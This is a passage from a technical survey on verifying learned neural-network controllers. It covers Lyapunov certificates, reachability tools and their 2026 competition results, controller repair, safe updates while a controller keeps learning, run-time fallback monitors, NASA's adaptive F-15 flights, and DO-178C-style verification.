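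For policies that had already finished training, Long and colleagues checked the condition only in sampled states. They tested 10,000 states for each pendulum policy and a million for each cart-pole policy, and the condition held in all of them. The paper calls this certification, but it is strong test evidence and not a proof. (They also left out a small region around the target, because trained policies often settle near it instead of exactly on it.)

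A verification program formally proved the condition throughout a region of starting states for controllers trained together with the Lyapunov function. It did so for a pendulum, a path-following vehicle and a simplified quadrotor. When the condition looked three steps ahead instead of one, the proved region for the pendulum more than doubled, from a volume of 42.9 to 89.6, but the regions for the other two grew by only about 10% each. The proofs also took longer.

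The multi-step condition gives a weaker safety guarantee than the one-step condition. Under the one-step condition, V never rises, so a run that starts with V below some level stays below it. The multi-step condition allows V to exceed that level for a while before it falls, so an engineer who needs both stability and a strict limit has to prove the limit separately.

### Proofs that look several steps ahead

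Mandal, Amir and colleagues also look several steps ahead in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, using a method called k-induction. Their controller steers a small spacecraft to dock with another. The spacecraft may start out moving the wrong way, so its distance to the target doesn't always fall. They therefore prove that from every state in a region, after some number of steps k, either the distance or the speed has fallen by at least a fixed amount ε. The spacecraft then can't drift away forever, because its speed would eventually have to drop below zero. If its speed were 0.4 and ε were 0.01, the speed could fall by ε at most 40 times.

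The original network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Proofs took a long time, and in many regions the solver found counterexamples for every k that Mandal and colleagues tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started less than a metre from the target, moved steadily away, and turned around only after many steps. They then reduced each layer to 20 neurons, replaced the curved activation functions with straight-line ones, limited training to starts within 5 metres of the target instead of 150, and rewarded movement towards it more strongly. With the new network, the spacecraft flew almost straight to the target.

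The solver then proved the property in all 71 subregions, with k between 1 and 12. Half of the subregions took less than 2 seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes. The proof applies only while the spacecraft stays in the range of positions and speeds that the solver checked. It also shows only that the spacecraft eventually starts to approach its target. Mandal and colleagues did not prove that it then keeps getting closer, and left that for later work.

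They obtained a more complete result with a function V that combines a barrier certificate and a Lyapunov function. V is at most β in every starting state and at least α in every unsafe state, where α > β. Wherever V is at most β and the spacecraft hasn't reached its goal, V falls by at least ε per step. V never goes below some value γ. The spacecraft can therefore never enter an unsafe state, and it must reach the goal within about (β − γ)/ε steps. With β = 5, γ = 0 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 500 steps.

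Mandal and colleagues train the controller and V together, then use a solver to search for states that break any of the conditions. They add those states to the training data with extra weight and retrain until the solver finds none. Unlike retraining on crashes alone, this loop produces a proof if it succeeds.

### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis can prove the invariant without a certificate function. A program takes the set of all starting states, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats this for each step. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, no run can become unsafe within the period covered. The program usually can't compute the sets exactly, so it encloses them in simpler shapes that are slightly too large.

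In the one-dimensional example, a program that encloses each quantity in an interval would find, for |x| ≤ 1, that 1.1x is between −1.1 and 1.1 and that u is between −0.65 and 0.65. Adding these intervals puts x⁺ between −1.75 and 1.75, although the true limits are −0.55 and 0.55, because the addition ignores the fact that u is negative when x is large and positive. If the program continued from the enlarged interval, under the same limit on the network's error, the interval would grow by at least 70% per step while the true one shrank.

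Splitting the starting set solves the problem here. For x between 0.5 and 1, 1.1x is between 0.55 and 1.1 and u is between −0.65 and −0.25, so x⁺ is between −0.1 and 0.85. For x between 0 and 0.5, x⁺ is between −0.35 and 0.6. The negative half is a mirror image. With four pieces, the program can prove that |x| stays within 1 for one step. Every piece ends up inside the original interval, so the bound also holds for all later steps. But splitting takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Four pieces for each of a quadrotor's 12 variables would make almost 17 million combinations.

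Mandal and colleagues tried a version of this for the docking problem and gave up. They divided the states into cells and recorded which cells the spacecraft could reach from each cell in one step. In the resulting map, every cell had a path that led out of the region. Many such paths are spurious. If one state in cell A leads to a state in cell B, and a different state in B leads to cell C, the map contains a path from A through B to C even if no real run follows it. Using smaller cells did not remove the problem.

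### Proved, falsified and unknown

Programs that attempt such proofs give one of three verdicts, and mixing them up can lead to serious mistakes.

| Verdict | What the program has shown | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | No run that meets the assumptions violates the condition in the period covered | Whether the assumptions are true of the real system |
| Falsified | At least one admissible run violates the condition | How common violations are |
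| Unknown | Neither of these | Whether the controller meets the condition |

"Unknown" usually means that the computed set overlaps the unsafe states, but the program can't determine whether a real run reaches them. The verdict depends on the program as well as the controller. Sasaki and colleagues describe the 2026 competition for neural-network controllers, in which one controller has to balance a pendulum with two links. The program CORA returned "unknown" after 6 seconds, while CROWN-Reach proved the condition in 67 seconds and JuliaReach proved it in about 14 minutes.

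A "falsified" verdict can also be wrong, because rounding in a simulation could produce a violation that isn't real. So when CORA finds a violating run, it computes a reachable set around that run to confirm the violation.

### What the 2026 programs could prove

Four programs attempted 12 problems in the competition, all on the same server. They differ mainly in the shapes they use to enclose sets of states. The networks have at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. The table shows how long the proofs took on some of the problems. A dash means no result. The fourth program, immrax, assumes that the network adjusts its action continuously, while the others assume it does so at fixed intervals.

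| Problem (hidden layers) | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (5 of 20 neurons) | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.49 s | 0.12 s |
| Small vehicle reaching a target (1 of 500) | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s | – |
| Quadrotor reaching a height (3 of 64) | 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard training (2 of 64) | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | unknown | – |
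| Navigation, robust training (2 of 64) | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking (2 of 256) | 40 s | unknown | – | unknown | – |

All four programs proved the cruise-control condition within a few seconds, although even a controller that never brakes would satisfy it for 5 seconds.

For the quadrotor, JuliaReach proved the condition only after shrinking the range of each uncertain starting value to a hundredth of its original size. CROWN-Reach covered the full range by splitting it into 1,024 pieces.

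The way a network is trained can make proofs about it easier. In the navigation problem, a robot has to pass an obstacle and reach a goal. A standard network was trained on individual states, and a robust one was trained on whole sets of states, with a penalty for bad behaviour anywhere in a set. CORA proved the condition about 180 times faster for the robust network than for the standard one. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard network but only 25 for the robust one.

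In the docking problem, simulations look stable, but the sets that CORA computes grow until they are useless. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that rises with its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curve of this limit. The starting states also leave little margin. The fastest permitted start has a speed of 0.396 m/s, and the limit at the closest starting position is 0.403 m/s, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed by 0.007 m/s at that position and speed would overlap the unsafe states. JuliaReach proved the condition after the range of starting velocities was halved, which raises the smallest starting margin to about 0.2 m/s.

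In the cart-pole problem, the controller has to steady a pole on a cart within 8 seconds and then keep it almost motionless for 2 more. CORA proved this in 227 seconds, but only from a smaller starting set. Each of the four ranges was cut to 40%, which leaves about 2.6% of the original set (0.4⁴). The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the proof has to follow 500 decisions, compared with 50 for the cruise control, and each decision can enlarge the computed set.

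The verdicts hardly changed from 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster on several problems. Sasaki and colleagues describe the networks as fairly simple, and researchers can analyse some much larger networks in isolation. The difficulty comes from the loop, in which the program has to repeatedly pass a set through the network and the plant.

### When the verdict depends on the assumptions

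A change in the assumptions can reverse a verdict. In one problem, a pendulum's angle must be between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this for a controller that chooses a new torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. With continuous adjustment, immrax found a run that was still outside the range after half a second. Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different closed loops. For the same reason, the 0.12-second proof for the cruise control doesn't strictly cover a controller that acts every tenth of a second.

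The other problem is an aircraft advisory system. An aircraft is descending towards another one about 130 feet below it. Every second, one of nine small networks outputs advice for the pilot to climb, descend or do nothing. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The pilot can follow most advice with several different accelerations. The programs tested two simplified pilots, one who always chooses the middle acceleration and one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

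| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | falsified |
| 25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 | falsified | falsified |

The original requirement covers every response the pilot is allowed to choose. At 22.5 feet per second, the system therefore fails the requirement, and the proof for the middle response applies only to pilots who always respond that way. Even at 19.5 feet per second, the two proofs don't automatically cover a pilot who varies the response, because a different response leads to a different state, which may lead to different advice in the next second.

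### Repairing a controller until the proof succeeds

When a proof fails, engineers can retrain the controller, but this may introduce new failures elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a program that changes the controller only where the proof requires it. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite grid and choose one fixed action for each cell. The controllers in the study are trained by ordinary methods but translate exactly into logic circuits, so ReachECO can compute the exact action for every cell and has to approximate only the plant.

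ReachECO computes reachable sets step by step. If a set might become unsafe in the next step, ReachECO searches for a different action that lets the system continue safely. If no such action exists, it goes back one step and searches for a safe continuation that is one step longer. It may have to go back several steps, as in the earlier example of a car that coasted until braking was too late.

Fixing separate problems may require different actions in the same cell. A solver therefore searches for one set of actions that satisfies all the requirements, giving priority to actions close to the original ones. ReachECO then repeats the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the change affects.

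As in the one-dimensional example, if the states reachable at one step all lie within those of the step before, no later step can add new states, and the proof holds for all time. Otherwise, the proof covers a fixed number of steps, or the program returns "unknown". Kresse and colleagues prove that whenever ReachECO returns a controller, no run from the starting states becomes unsafe in the period covered.

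ReachECO was tested on three tasks. In a cruise-control task, where the car ahead drives at constant speed, it repaired all five controllers and proved that the repaired versions avoid a collision for all time. This took about 2 seconds per controller when ReachECO was given a description of the states from which a crash is unavoidable, and 19 seconds when it had to find those states itself, with full braking as the only alternative action. With the description, the repairs changed about 8% of the cells, compared with 97% for a method that retrained the same controllers until they passed.

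In a docking task, ReachECO proved that three new controllers stay safe until they dock, which takes more than 850 steps. The proofs covered a larger starting region than the competition's and took between 15 and 65 minutes each. One controller needed no changes, another needed changes in 5 cells, and the third needed changes in 3,309, less than a thousandth of a percent of its cells. Before those changes, only 76% of the third controller's simulated runs were safe. The competition's own docking network has no such grid of cells, so these results don't change its verdict of "unknown".

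The third task is a modified version of the navigation problem. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells and obtained a proof for the repaired controller in 42 seconds. The simulated runs had almost never entered some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues can't say whether those cells contained a rare fault or the analysis was too conservative, so the verdict for the original controller is still "unknown".

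## Keeping the guarantee while the controller goes on learning

A proof about a fixed controller covers one set of network weights. If the controller keeps learning in operation, its weights change, and the proof and any test results may soon no longer apply. Engineers can allow only updates that provably do no harm, limit how much updates can change the policy, or repeat a set of tests after each update. They can also monitor the controller in operation and take over from it when it comes close to a violation.

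### How updates void earlier evidence

In the one-dimensional example of the previous section, a deviation x follows x⁺ = 1.1x + u, and the control law u = −0.6x keeps |x| ≤ 1. Suppose the controller also earns reward for saving energy, and each night's training reduces the size of the coefficient by 0.02. After 25 nights the law is u = −0.1x, so the deviation stays constant and |x| ≤ 1 still just holds. After the 26th night it is u = −0.08x, and the deviation grows by 2% per step. A tester who compared each version only with the one before would never see a large difference, but checking |x| ≤ 1 would reveal the fault on the 26th night.

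In a neural network, one weight usually affects the output in many states, so training that corrects the controller's behaviour in one situation can make it worse in another. This happened when Kang and colleagues retrained a walking robot on its crashes.

Learning can even go wrong because the controller is doing well. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, describes controllers that learn how an aircraft responds to its control inputs. When control is good, the inputs hardly change, but sensor noise still makes the aircraft appear to move. The algorithm then fits the noise to the tiny changes in the inputs, and its estimates of the aircraft's response drift towards zero. Engineers can pause learning when this happens, or add small deliberate movements to keep the data informative, but these fixes are very difficult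 to verify.

The update rule can also be unstable. Suppose each update corrects a weight by K times its remaining error, so the error is multiplied by 1 − K. With K = 0.5, the error halves each time. With K = 2.5, the error changes sign and grows by half each time, so the weight swings further from the right value. A low K is safer but slower, and Jacklin and colleagues point out that a system flying an aircraft may have only a few seconds to learn something useful.

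### Changes that provably preserve the condition

For some kinds of controller, one can prove in advance that certain updates are harmless. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) does this for agents whose plans are finite automata. Such a plan has a limited number of states, and each transition between them has a condition that determines when the agent takes it.

In Gordon's example, a carrier rover on another planet collects samples from a distant rover and delivers them to a lander. An invariance property forbids a combination of actions, such as the carrier delivering while the lander is transmitting to Earth. A response property requires one action to follow another. For example, if the distant rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive. The table shows which changes to a single plan preserve properties that held before the change.

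| Change to the plan | Invariance | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or an action, or narrow a condition | Preserved | Preserved |
| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state, or let the agent stay in that state | Preserved | May fail |
| Add a transition or widen a condition | May fail | May fail |
| Move a condition to a new transition that leads to another state | May fail | May fail |

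Deletion is safe because the old plan already allowed every sequence of actions that the new plan allows. If the lander's transmitter breaks, for example, the lander can delete the action "transmit" from its plan without checking the plan's properties again. But a plan with no possible runs would satisfy every property vacuously, so Gordon requires a separate check that the plan is still usable.

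Moving a condition within a state preserves invariance because it makes no new state or action reachable. It can still break a response property, since the agent may now repeat the same action forever and never reach the required response.

This second result does not hold when several agents each change their own plan. Suppose the lander learns to stay in its transmitting state in a situation where it used to switch to receiving, while the carrier moves on to its delivering state. The lander may then be transmitting while the carrier delivers, which is the forbidden combination. Deleting and narrowing remain safe with several agents.

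For the other changes, Gordon developed checks that examine only what the change could have affected. If an update widens the condition on a transition, the check for an invariance property tests whether the agent can reach the transition and whether any newly permitted action is forbidden. Nothing later in the plan needs checking, because the transition leads to a state the agent could already reach.

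In the timing experiments, three agents had plans with 45 states each, which makes 91,125 combined states. After an update widened a condition in the combined plan, a full check of an invariance property took 0.205 seconds on average, and the incremental check took 0.000002 seconds. For a more general change to one agent's plan, the checking time fell from 0.21 seconds to 0.0005 seconds, and rebuilding the combined plan also got faster by a similar amount. None of the general changes broke a property, so those timings cover only harmless updates.

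For response properties, the fast check reduced the time much more, from 48 minutes to 6 millionths of a second, but half of its verdicts at this size were false alarms. Gordon argues that an agent can tolerate this because it can try a long sequence of other updates in the time one full check would take.

Updates that only delete transitions are the safest, but they never let the agent learn a new response. A neural network has no list of transitions to delete from, so the closest equivalent is to forbid certain actions in certain states. If a proof covers every action the controller may choose, the proof still holds when some of those actions are forbidden, as long as at least one remains in each state.

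### A budget for updates

A proof can also cover a whole range of policies. In the one-dimensional example, write the policy as u = −0.6x + e, where e is its difference from the reference law. The next deviation is then 0.5x + e. If |x| ≤ 1 and |e| ≤ 0.5, then

|x⁺| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Every policy within 0.5 of −0.6x therefore keeps |x| ≤ 1. After an update, engineers only need to check that the new policy is still within 0.5 of −0.6x for every x from −1 to 1, without writing a new proof. The policy u = −0.08x fails the check, because at x = 1 it differs from the reference by 0.52. Updates can even happen in the middle of a run, because the argument covers one step at a time and doesn't depend on which policy acted before.

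Engineers have to measure the budget from the fixed reference law. If each new version only had to be within 0.5 of the previous one, the policy could drift without limit.

The budget also excludes some good policies. The law u = −1.2x would shrink the deviation to a tenth of its size in one step, but at x = 1 it differs from the reference by 0.6, which exceeds the budget. The exact requirement is |1.1x + u| ≤ 1, which at x = 1 permits any action from −2.1 to −0.1, while the budget permits only −1.1 to −0.1. In a plant with many variables, the exact set of safe actions is usually much harder to compute, so engineers may have to accept a budget that rules out some good policies.

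A budget guarantees only the condition for which engineers calculated it. With e = 0.5 at every step, a deviation of 1 stays at 1 forever, so this budget doesn't guarantee that the system settles. To guarantee that the deviation approaches a band of ±0.1, engineers would have to cut the budget to 0.05. Uncertainty about the plant also uses part of the budget. If the growth factor could be 1.15 instead of 1.1, and a disturbance could add 0.1 per step, only 0.35 would remain for learning.

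Engineers can put a limiter between the network and the actuator instead of checking each new network. The limiter replaces any action outside the range −0.6x ± 0.5 with the nearest permitted one, so the condition holds whatever the network has learned. But the limiter relies on the measured x. If that reading can be wrong by up to 0.1, the reference action can be wrong by up to 0.06, so the limiter should narrow the range to ±0.44.

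### Rerunning a fixed suite of tests

When no proof is available, engineers can rerun a suite of invariants after each update and accept the new version only if it passes. The last accepted version stays in service until a new one passes.

The suite should keep every run that has ever revealed a violation, with its starting state and random choices. It should also keep tests from the original operating conditions, even if those conditions have become rare. Suppose the machine in the example runs empty for a month, so that the deviation shrinks by itself (x⁺ = 0.5x + u). A controller that saves energy will learn to do nothing, which works well until the load returns and the deviation grows by 10% per step. Testers therefore have to check that the controller both adapts to the new conditions and can still handle the old ones. If the controller will keep learning in service, some of the tests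 should also run with learning switched on.

Testers should add situations from real operation in which the controller came close to violating an invariant to the test set. They should also repeat the search for violations on the current version, because they ran earlier searches on a different policy, with its own weak points.

As with any retraining, some tests have to stay hidden from the learning algorithm. Drawing a fresh random sample of tests for each update keeps them hidden and also avoids missing the same fault every time.

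Frequent updates require larger samples. An update that makes the controller fail in 0.2% of runs has a 5% chance of passing 1,500 random runs. If the controller updates daily and one update in ten is that bad, about two bad updates a year will pass. To keep the chance of accepting any bad update in a year below 5%, even if all 365 are bad, testers need about 4,400 runs per update. With the walking robot's simulator in Kang and colleagues' study, at a tenth of a second per run, this would take about seven minutes. With their driving simulator, at about 20 seconds per run, it would take a day on one computer.

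### Handing over to a verified controller

If a controller has to adapt within seconds, there isn't time to run a test suite after each change. Engineers can instead use run-time assurance, which lets the controller act but intervenes before it causes a violation. In the Simplex architecture, a small program switches from the learning controller to a simple, verified one when the system gets close to a violation. In shielding, a program checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

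For both methods, engineers have to prove that the fallback maintains the condition when started from any state in some set. They also have to prove that the switching rule gives the fallback control while the system is still in that set, whatever the learning controller does before the next check. The run also has to start in the set. Neither method requires a proof about the learning controller.

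Suppose the actuator in the one-dimensional example can push by at most 0.5 in either direction. The fallback uses u = −0.6x up to this limit, and from any |x| ≤ 1 it brings the next deviation to 0.6 or less. The learning controller may act while |x| ≤ 0.45, because its worst action would then lead to a deviation of 1.1 × 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.995. Switching to the fallback at 0.9 would be too late, since one bad action could already take the deviation to 1.49.

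With this rule, the faulty policy u = −0.08x does no harm. From a start at 0.1, the deviation passes 0.45 at step 76, and the fallback then halves it in one step. After that, the fallback acts about once every 36 steps. Without the fallback, the deviation would exceed 1 at step 117. Engineers should record how often the fallback acts, because a rising rate may be the first sign that learning has gone wrong.

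A shield would interfere less, because it checks the proposed action instead of assuming the worst one. It would allow any action with |1.1x + u| ≤ 1, so the faulty policy could act until the deviation reached about 0.98. But a small error in the measured x or the plant model could then cause a violation, so a real shield needs a margin for both.

The monitor must check that the condition can be maintained in future steps as well as that it holds now. If the actuator could push by only 0.05, a deviation of 0.6 would grow to at least 0.61 in the next step, and no controller could stop it from eventually exceeding 1. The monitor would therefore have to keep the system within |x| ≤ 0.5, the set of recoverable states.

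Intervening usually reduces performance somewhat. In Kekatos and colleagues' simulated evacuation missions, blocking forbidden actions prevented every breach of the rules on sharing records, but 15% of the missions then failed to deliver the casualty's record. The planner in that experiment didn't learn, but the monitor's conditions would also apply to one that did, because the monitor used only the stream of events.

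When the controller is still learning, the shield's intervention also affects the training data. Suppose the controller proposes a dangerous action, the shield replaces it, and the outcome is good. If the training program stores the good outcome with the dangerous proposal, the controller learns that the proposal was right. The program should instead store the outcome with the action the actuator carried out, and may need to penalise the proposal separately.

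### NASA's adaptive F-15

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes NASA flights in 2006 in which a neural network learned in real time aboard a research aircraft. NASA wanted to keep a damaged aircraft controllable without the designers having to foresee the damage.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a heavily modified F-15 flown by a conventional controller, which was designed to make the aircraft move like a reference model with good handling. Three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to the controller's commands. The networks had 23 adjustable weights in total. Every 0.0125 seconds, a learning rule changed the weights according to the remaining error, while a damping term restrained them.

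Several features limited what the networks could do. Each network's output was a weighted sum of its inputs, and the engineers put limits on the weights, which worked like an update budget. "Dead zones" switched learning off for small errors. The engineers set them 20% above the errors they observed while flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator. The learning software ran on a separate research processor, while limits and safety monitors ran on the flight-critical computers.

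For the main test, the software froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching force and also made the aircraft roll. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft under three conditions: no failure, the simulated failure, and the simulated failure with learning switched on.

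Learning generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft developed a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses keep the oscillation going. In a separate summary, Bosworth reports that the weights moved in the right direction, and that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm learning. The safety system disengaged the experiment only after very aggressive pilot inputs. Bosworth describes the oscillation as an interaction between the pilot's adaptation and the system's. The team began work on an improved network.

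Simulation could not determine how the pilot and the networks would adapt to each other. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes made their predictions with a linear model that required constant weights, so they froze the weights at their values from the end of the formation task. The model therefore described the controller at only one moment of its learning. The aerodynamic model was also inaccurate. In another test, software was supposed to make the aircraft less stable, but according to Bosworth the real aircraft remained more stable than the model predicted. The engineers also had no established limit on how much a pitch command may make an aircraft roll, so they had no number to put into an invariant.

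NASA's researchers also worked on ways to analyse and monitor such networks. Jacklin and colleagues describe stability proofs that use Lyapunov functions, the energy-like quantities from the previous section. These proofs can show that the error between desired and actual behaviour eventually stays within some bound. But the theory doesn't give the size of the bound or the time needed to reach it, so it can't show, for example, that an aircraft recovers within five seconds.

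A second method, the Confidence Tool, estimates the variance of the network's output while the network learns. A small variance suggests that the output is reliable, and a large one can be a signal to stop learning. The tool doesn't show whether the network has reached the best solution or a poorer one that small changes don't improve. Because a network can be consistently wrong, a monitor on the aircraft's behaviour is still necessary.

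The learning code can also fail. Thompson and colleagues found the "not a number" failures in a 2001 research model of this controller, and the failures disappeared when the team repeated the tests without the networks. The team traced the fault to the roll network, which passed a value to an exponential function without limiting its size. Adding a limit removed the failures. A program that exhaustively explores software states found the exact cause when it analysed the roll network alone, but it ran out of memory during its first pass on the full control loop.

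The F-15 tests also reveal a weakness of fallback controllers. The engineers simulated a jammed tail surface with a software command that they could cancel. If the surface had really jammed, switching off the networks would have left the pilot with a conventional controller whose handling had deteriorated. The damage that makes learning necessary may also invalidate the proof about the fallback, so engineers have to verify the fallback for damaged aircraft too.

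### When evidence expires

Test evidence can become outdated even if nobody announces an update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions that they make about the system under test. One group concerns stability, including the assumption that old evidence still describes the current system. An agent that accumulates memory, for example, may behave differently from one week to the next. The paper covers AI agents that pursue goals and use tools, and excludes classical machine learning, so its argument applies to a small motor controller only by analogy.

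Richard and colleagues propose defining the conditions under which evidence expires and making someone responsible for acting on them. People then keep deciding whether to use a system throughout its service, instead of deciding only at the first approval. For a learning controller, the conditions depend on the kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What makes it expire | How to renew it |
|---|---|---|
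| Random runs without violations | Any update to the policy, or new conditions of use | New random runs |
| Proof for an update budget | A policy outside the budget, or a plant outside the assumed range | A new bound, or a smaller budget |
| Proof for a fallback and its switching rule | Changes in the plant, sensors or actuators beyond those the proof allows | New measurements and a new proof |

Engineers can sometimes calculate when a proof will expire. If the policy in the earlier example has a budget of 0.4 instead of the full 0.5, then for a growth factor a between 1.1 and 1.6, the next deviation is at most (a − 0.6) + 0.4. This stays within 1 as long as a is at most 1.2. If wear raises a from 1.1 by 0.01 per month, the proof expires after ten months. The person responsible could then reduce the budget or switch learning off. Without learning, the reference law u = −0.6x keeps |x| ≤ 1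 until a reaches 1.6, if the actuator is strong enough to apply it.

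## How invariant testing compares with conventional verification of control software

Engineers had established ways to verify hand-written aircraft controllers long before anyone trained one. Most of the evidence from these methods is about the program: why each part is there, whether the tests exercised it, and how much error the design tolerates. Behavioural invariants are instead checked against the program's runs. Some of the conventional evidence is nearly worthless for a trained network, but much of it is still useful.

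### From a requirement to a line of code

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. (EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes it as ED-12C.) Engineers first assign the software a level based on how its failure could affect the aircraft. The levels run from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). At level A, developers have to meet 71 objectives, one of which is that the source code traces to detailed requirements.

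Suppose an engine's shaft must never turn faster than 105% of its rated speed. A software requirement might be to cut the fuel flow when the measured speed passes 103%. A more detailed requirement gives the calculation, and a few lines of code carry it out. The developers record the links from the speed limit down to the code. Reviewers can follow these links down to check that some code enforces the limit, or up from any line of code to find out why it is there. If a line isn't linked to a requirement, the developers have to explain or remove it.

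For certification, engineers also examine what the software does when equipment fails, inputs are invalid or sensor data deteriorate, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

Other methods find errors that reviewers tend to miss. Static analysis tools examine code without running it, and can sometimes prove that no input will cause a division by zero or a number too large to store. Model checking tools explore every state a design can reach. This works best for the logic that switches between modes such as climb, cruise and landing, because that logic has relatively few states. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers connect the real flight computer to a simulated aircraft that runs in real time. These tests can reveal late outputs or swapped sensor channels, which a simulation on a desktop computer may not reproduce.

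### Structural coverage and MC/DC

Under DO-178C, testers derive tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The simplest way to show this is to change one condition while the others stay the same.

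For example, a jet's thrust reversers, which direct thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing, might be required to deploy if the pilot has pulled the lever and at least one of the two main wheels carries weight. The decision in the code is "lever and (left or right)". Its three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Lever pulled | Weight on left wheel | Weight on right wheel | Deploy |
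|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, and the outcome changes with it. Tests 1 and 3 show the effect of the left wheel, and tests 3 and 4 show the effect of the right wheel. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests. Ten conditions therefore need at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

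Suppose the programmer forgot the right wheel and wrote "lever and left". Tests 1 to 3 still pass, and they achieve full MC/DC of the faulty decision because it has only two conditions. Test 4 reveals the mistake, but the tester has that test only because the requirement mentions the right wheel. Coverage only shows which parts of the existing code the tests missed, so it can't reveal a condition the programmer left out.

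### Stability margins from linear analysis

Full coverage doesn't show whether an aircraft will oscillate. To find out, control engineers pick an operating point, such as level flight at a given speed and altitude, and approximate the aircraft's behaviour near it with a linear model. They then calculate how wrong the model could be before the closed loop became unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop could respond more strongly than expected before reaching that point, and the phase margin is how much additional lag it could tolerate. Common targets for flight controls are a gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of two) and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

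The earlier one-dimensional example shows how this works. A deviation x grows by 10% per step without control, and the control law is u = −0.6x. If the actuator pushes k times as hard as expected, then

x⁺ = (1.1 − 0.6k)x.

The deviation shrinks as long as the number in brackets is between −1 and 1, so k can be anything between 1/6 and 3.5. If the controller acts on a measurement that is one step old, the deviation oscillates but still shrinks by about 23% per step on average. If the measurement is two steps old, the oscillation grows by about 0.4% per step.

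This short calculation covers every starting deviation and every k in the range, as long as the linear model is accurate. An aircraft responds differently at different speeds and altitudes, so engineers repeat the calculation at many operating points and often adjust the controller's settings from one point to the next.

### What fails for a trained network

Traceability is the first part of conventional verification to fail for a learned model. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee that is writing an aviation standard for machine learning, contrasts conventional development with machine learning. In conventional development, people design software that other people can understand, and its source code traces to functional requirements. A machine-learning model comes from data, its design is hard for people to understand, and its details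 don't trace to what the function needs.

The cruise-control network from the earlier example has five layers of 20 neurons, which comes to about 1,800 adjustable numbers. A developer can trace the network as a whole to the requirement "keep a safe distance", but cannot trace a particular weight of 0.37 to any requirement. A reviewer who found 0.73 instead would have no reason to object.

Engineers can try to replace the missing links with a structured safety argument. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building such arguments, to reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding. The developers build the argument iteratively, but it still needs evidence about the vehicle's behaviour, which invariant tests can provide.

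Code coverage can still be measured, but it shows almost nothing about how thoroughly a network has been tested. The code of a typical network multiplies, adds, and, in a common design, replaces negative results with zero. The only interesting decision in this code is whether a result is negative. In a network with 100 neurons, one input triggers that decision 100 times, usually with both outcomes, so one test can achieve full MC/DC. An untrained network with random weights would usually score just as well. The single test also exercises only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations in which the 100 neurons could in principle be on or off.

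Linear margins are still correct where they apply, but they cover less for a learned controller. Suppose a network behaves exactly like u = −0.6x near the target, so its gain margin there is 3.5, but pushes the wrong way, with u = 0.3, when x is between 0.7 and 0.8. From x = 0.75, the next deviation is 1.1 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.125, which violates |x| ≤ 1. An engineer could not detect this from the margin calculated at the target. A hand-written controller can also behave differently far from its operating point, for instance because the actuator reaches its limit, but an engineer can usually see in the code where that happens.

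Retesting after a change also takes more work. If a developer moves the fuel cut-off from 103% to 102%, the recorded links show which tests to repeat. But a training program may change all of a network's weights at once, and no links show which situations are affected. Kang and colleagues' retrained walking robot, for example, failed in some situations that the original had handled.

### What carries over

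Requirements on the closed loop carry over unchanged from conventional to learned controllers. The formula G[0, 5 s] (D ≥ 10 + 1.4v) refers to a distance and a speed, so the monitor evaluates it the same way whether a person wrote the controller or a training program produced it. Engineers can use the same simulator and tests for both kinds of controller, and the same flight computer for hardware-in-the-loop tests. Those tests may reveal how a network responds to late or badly scaled sensor signals that did not occur in training.

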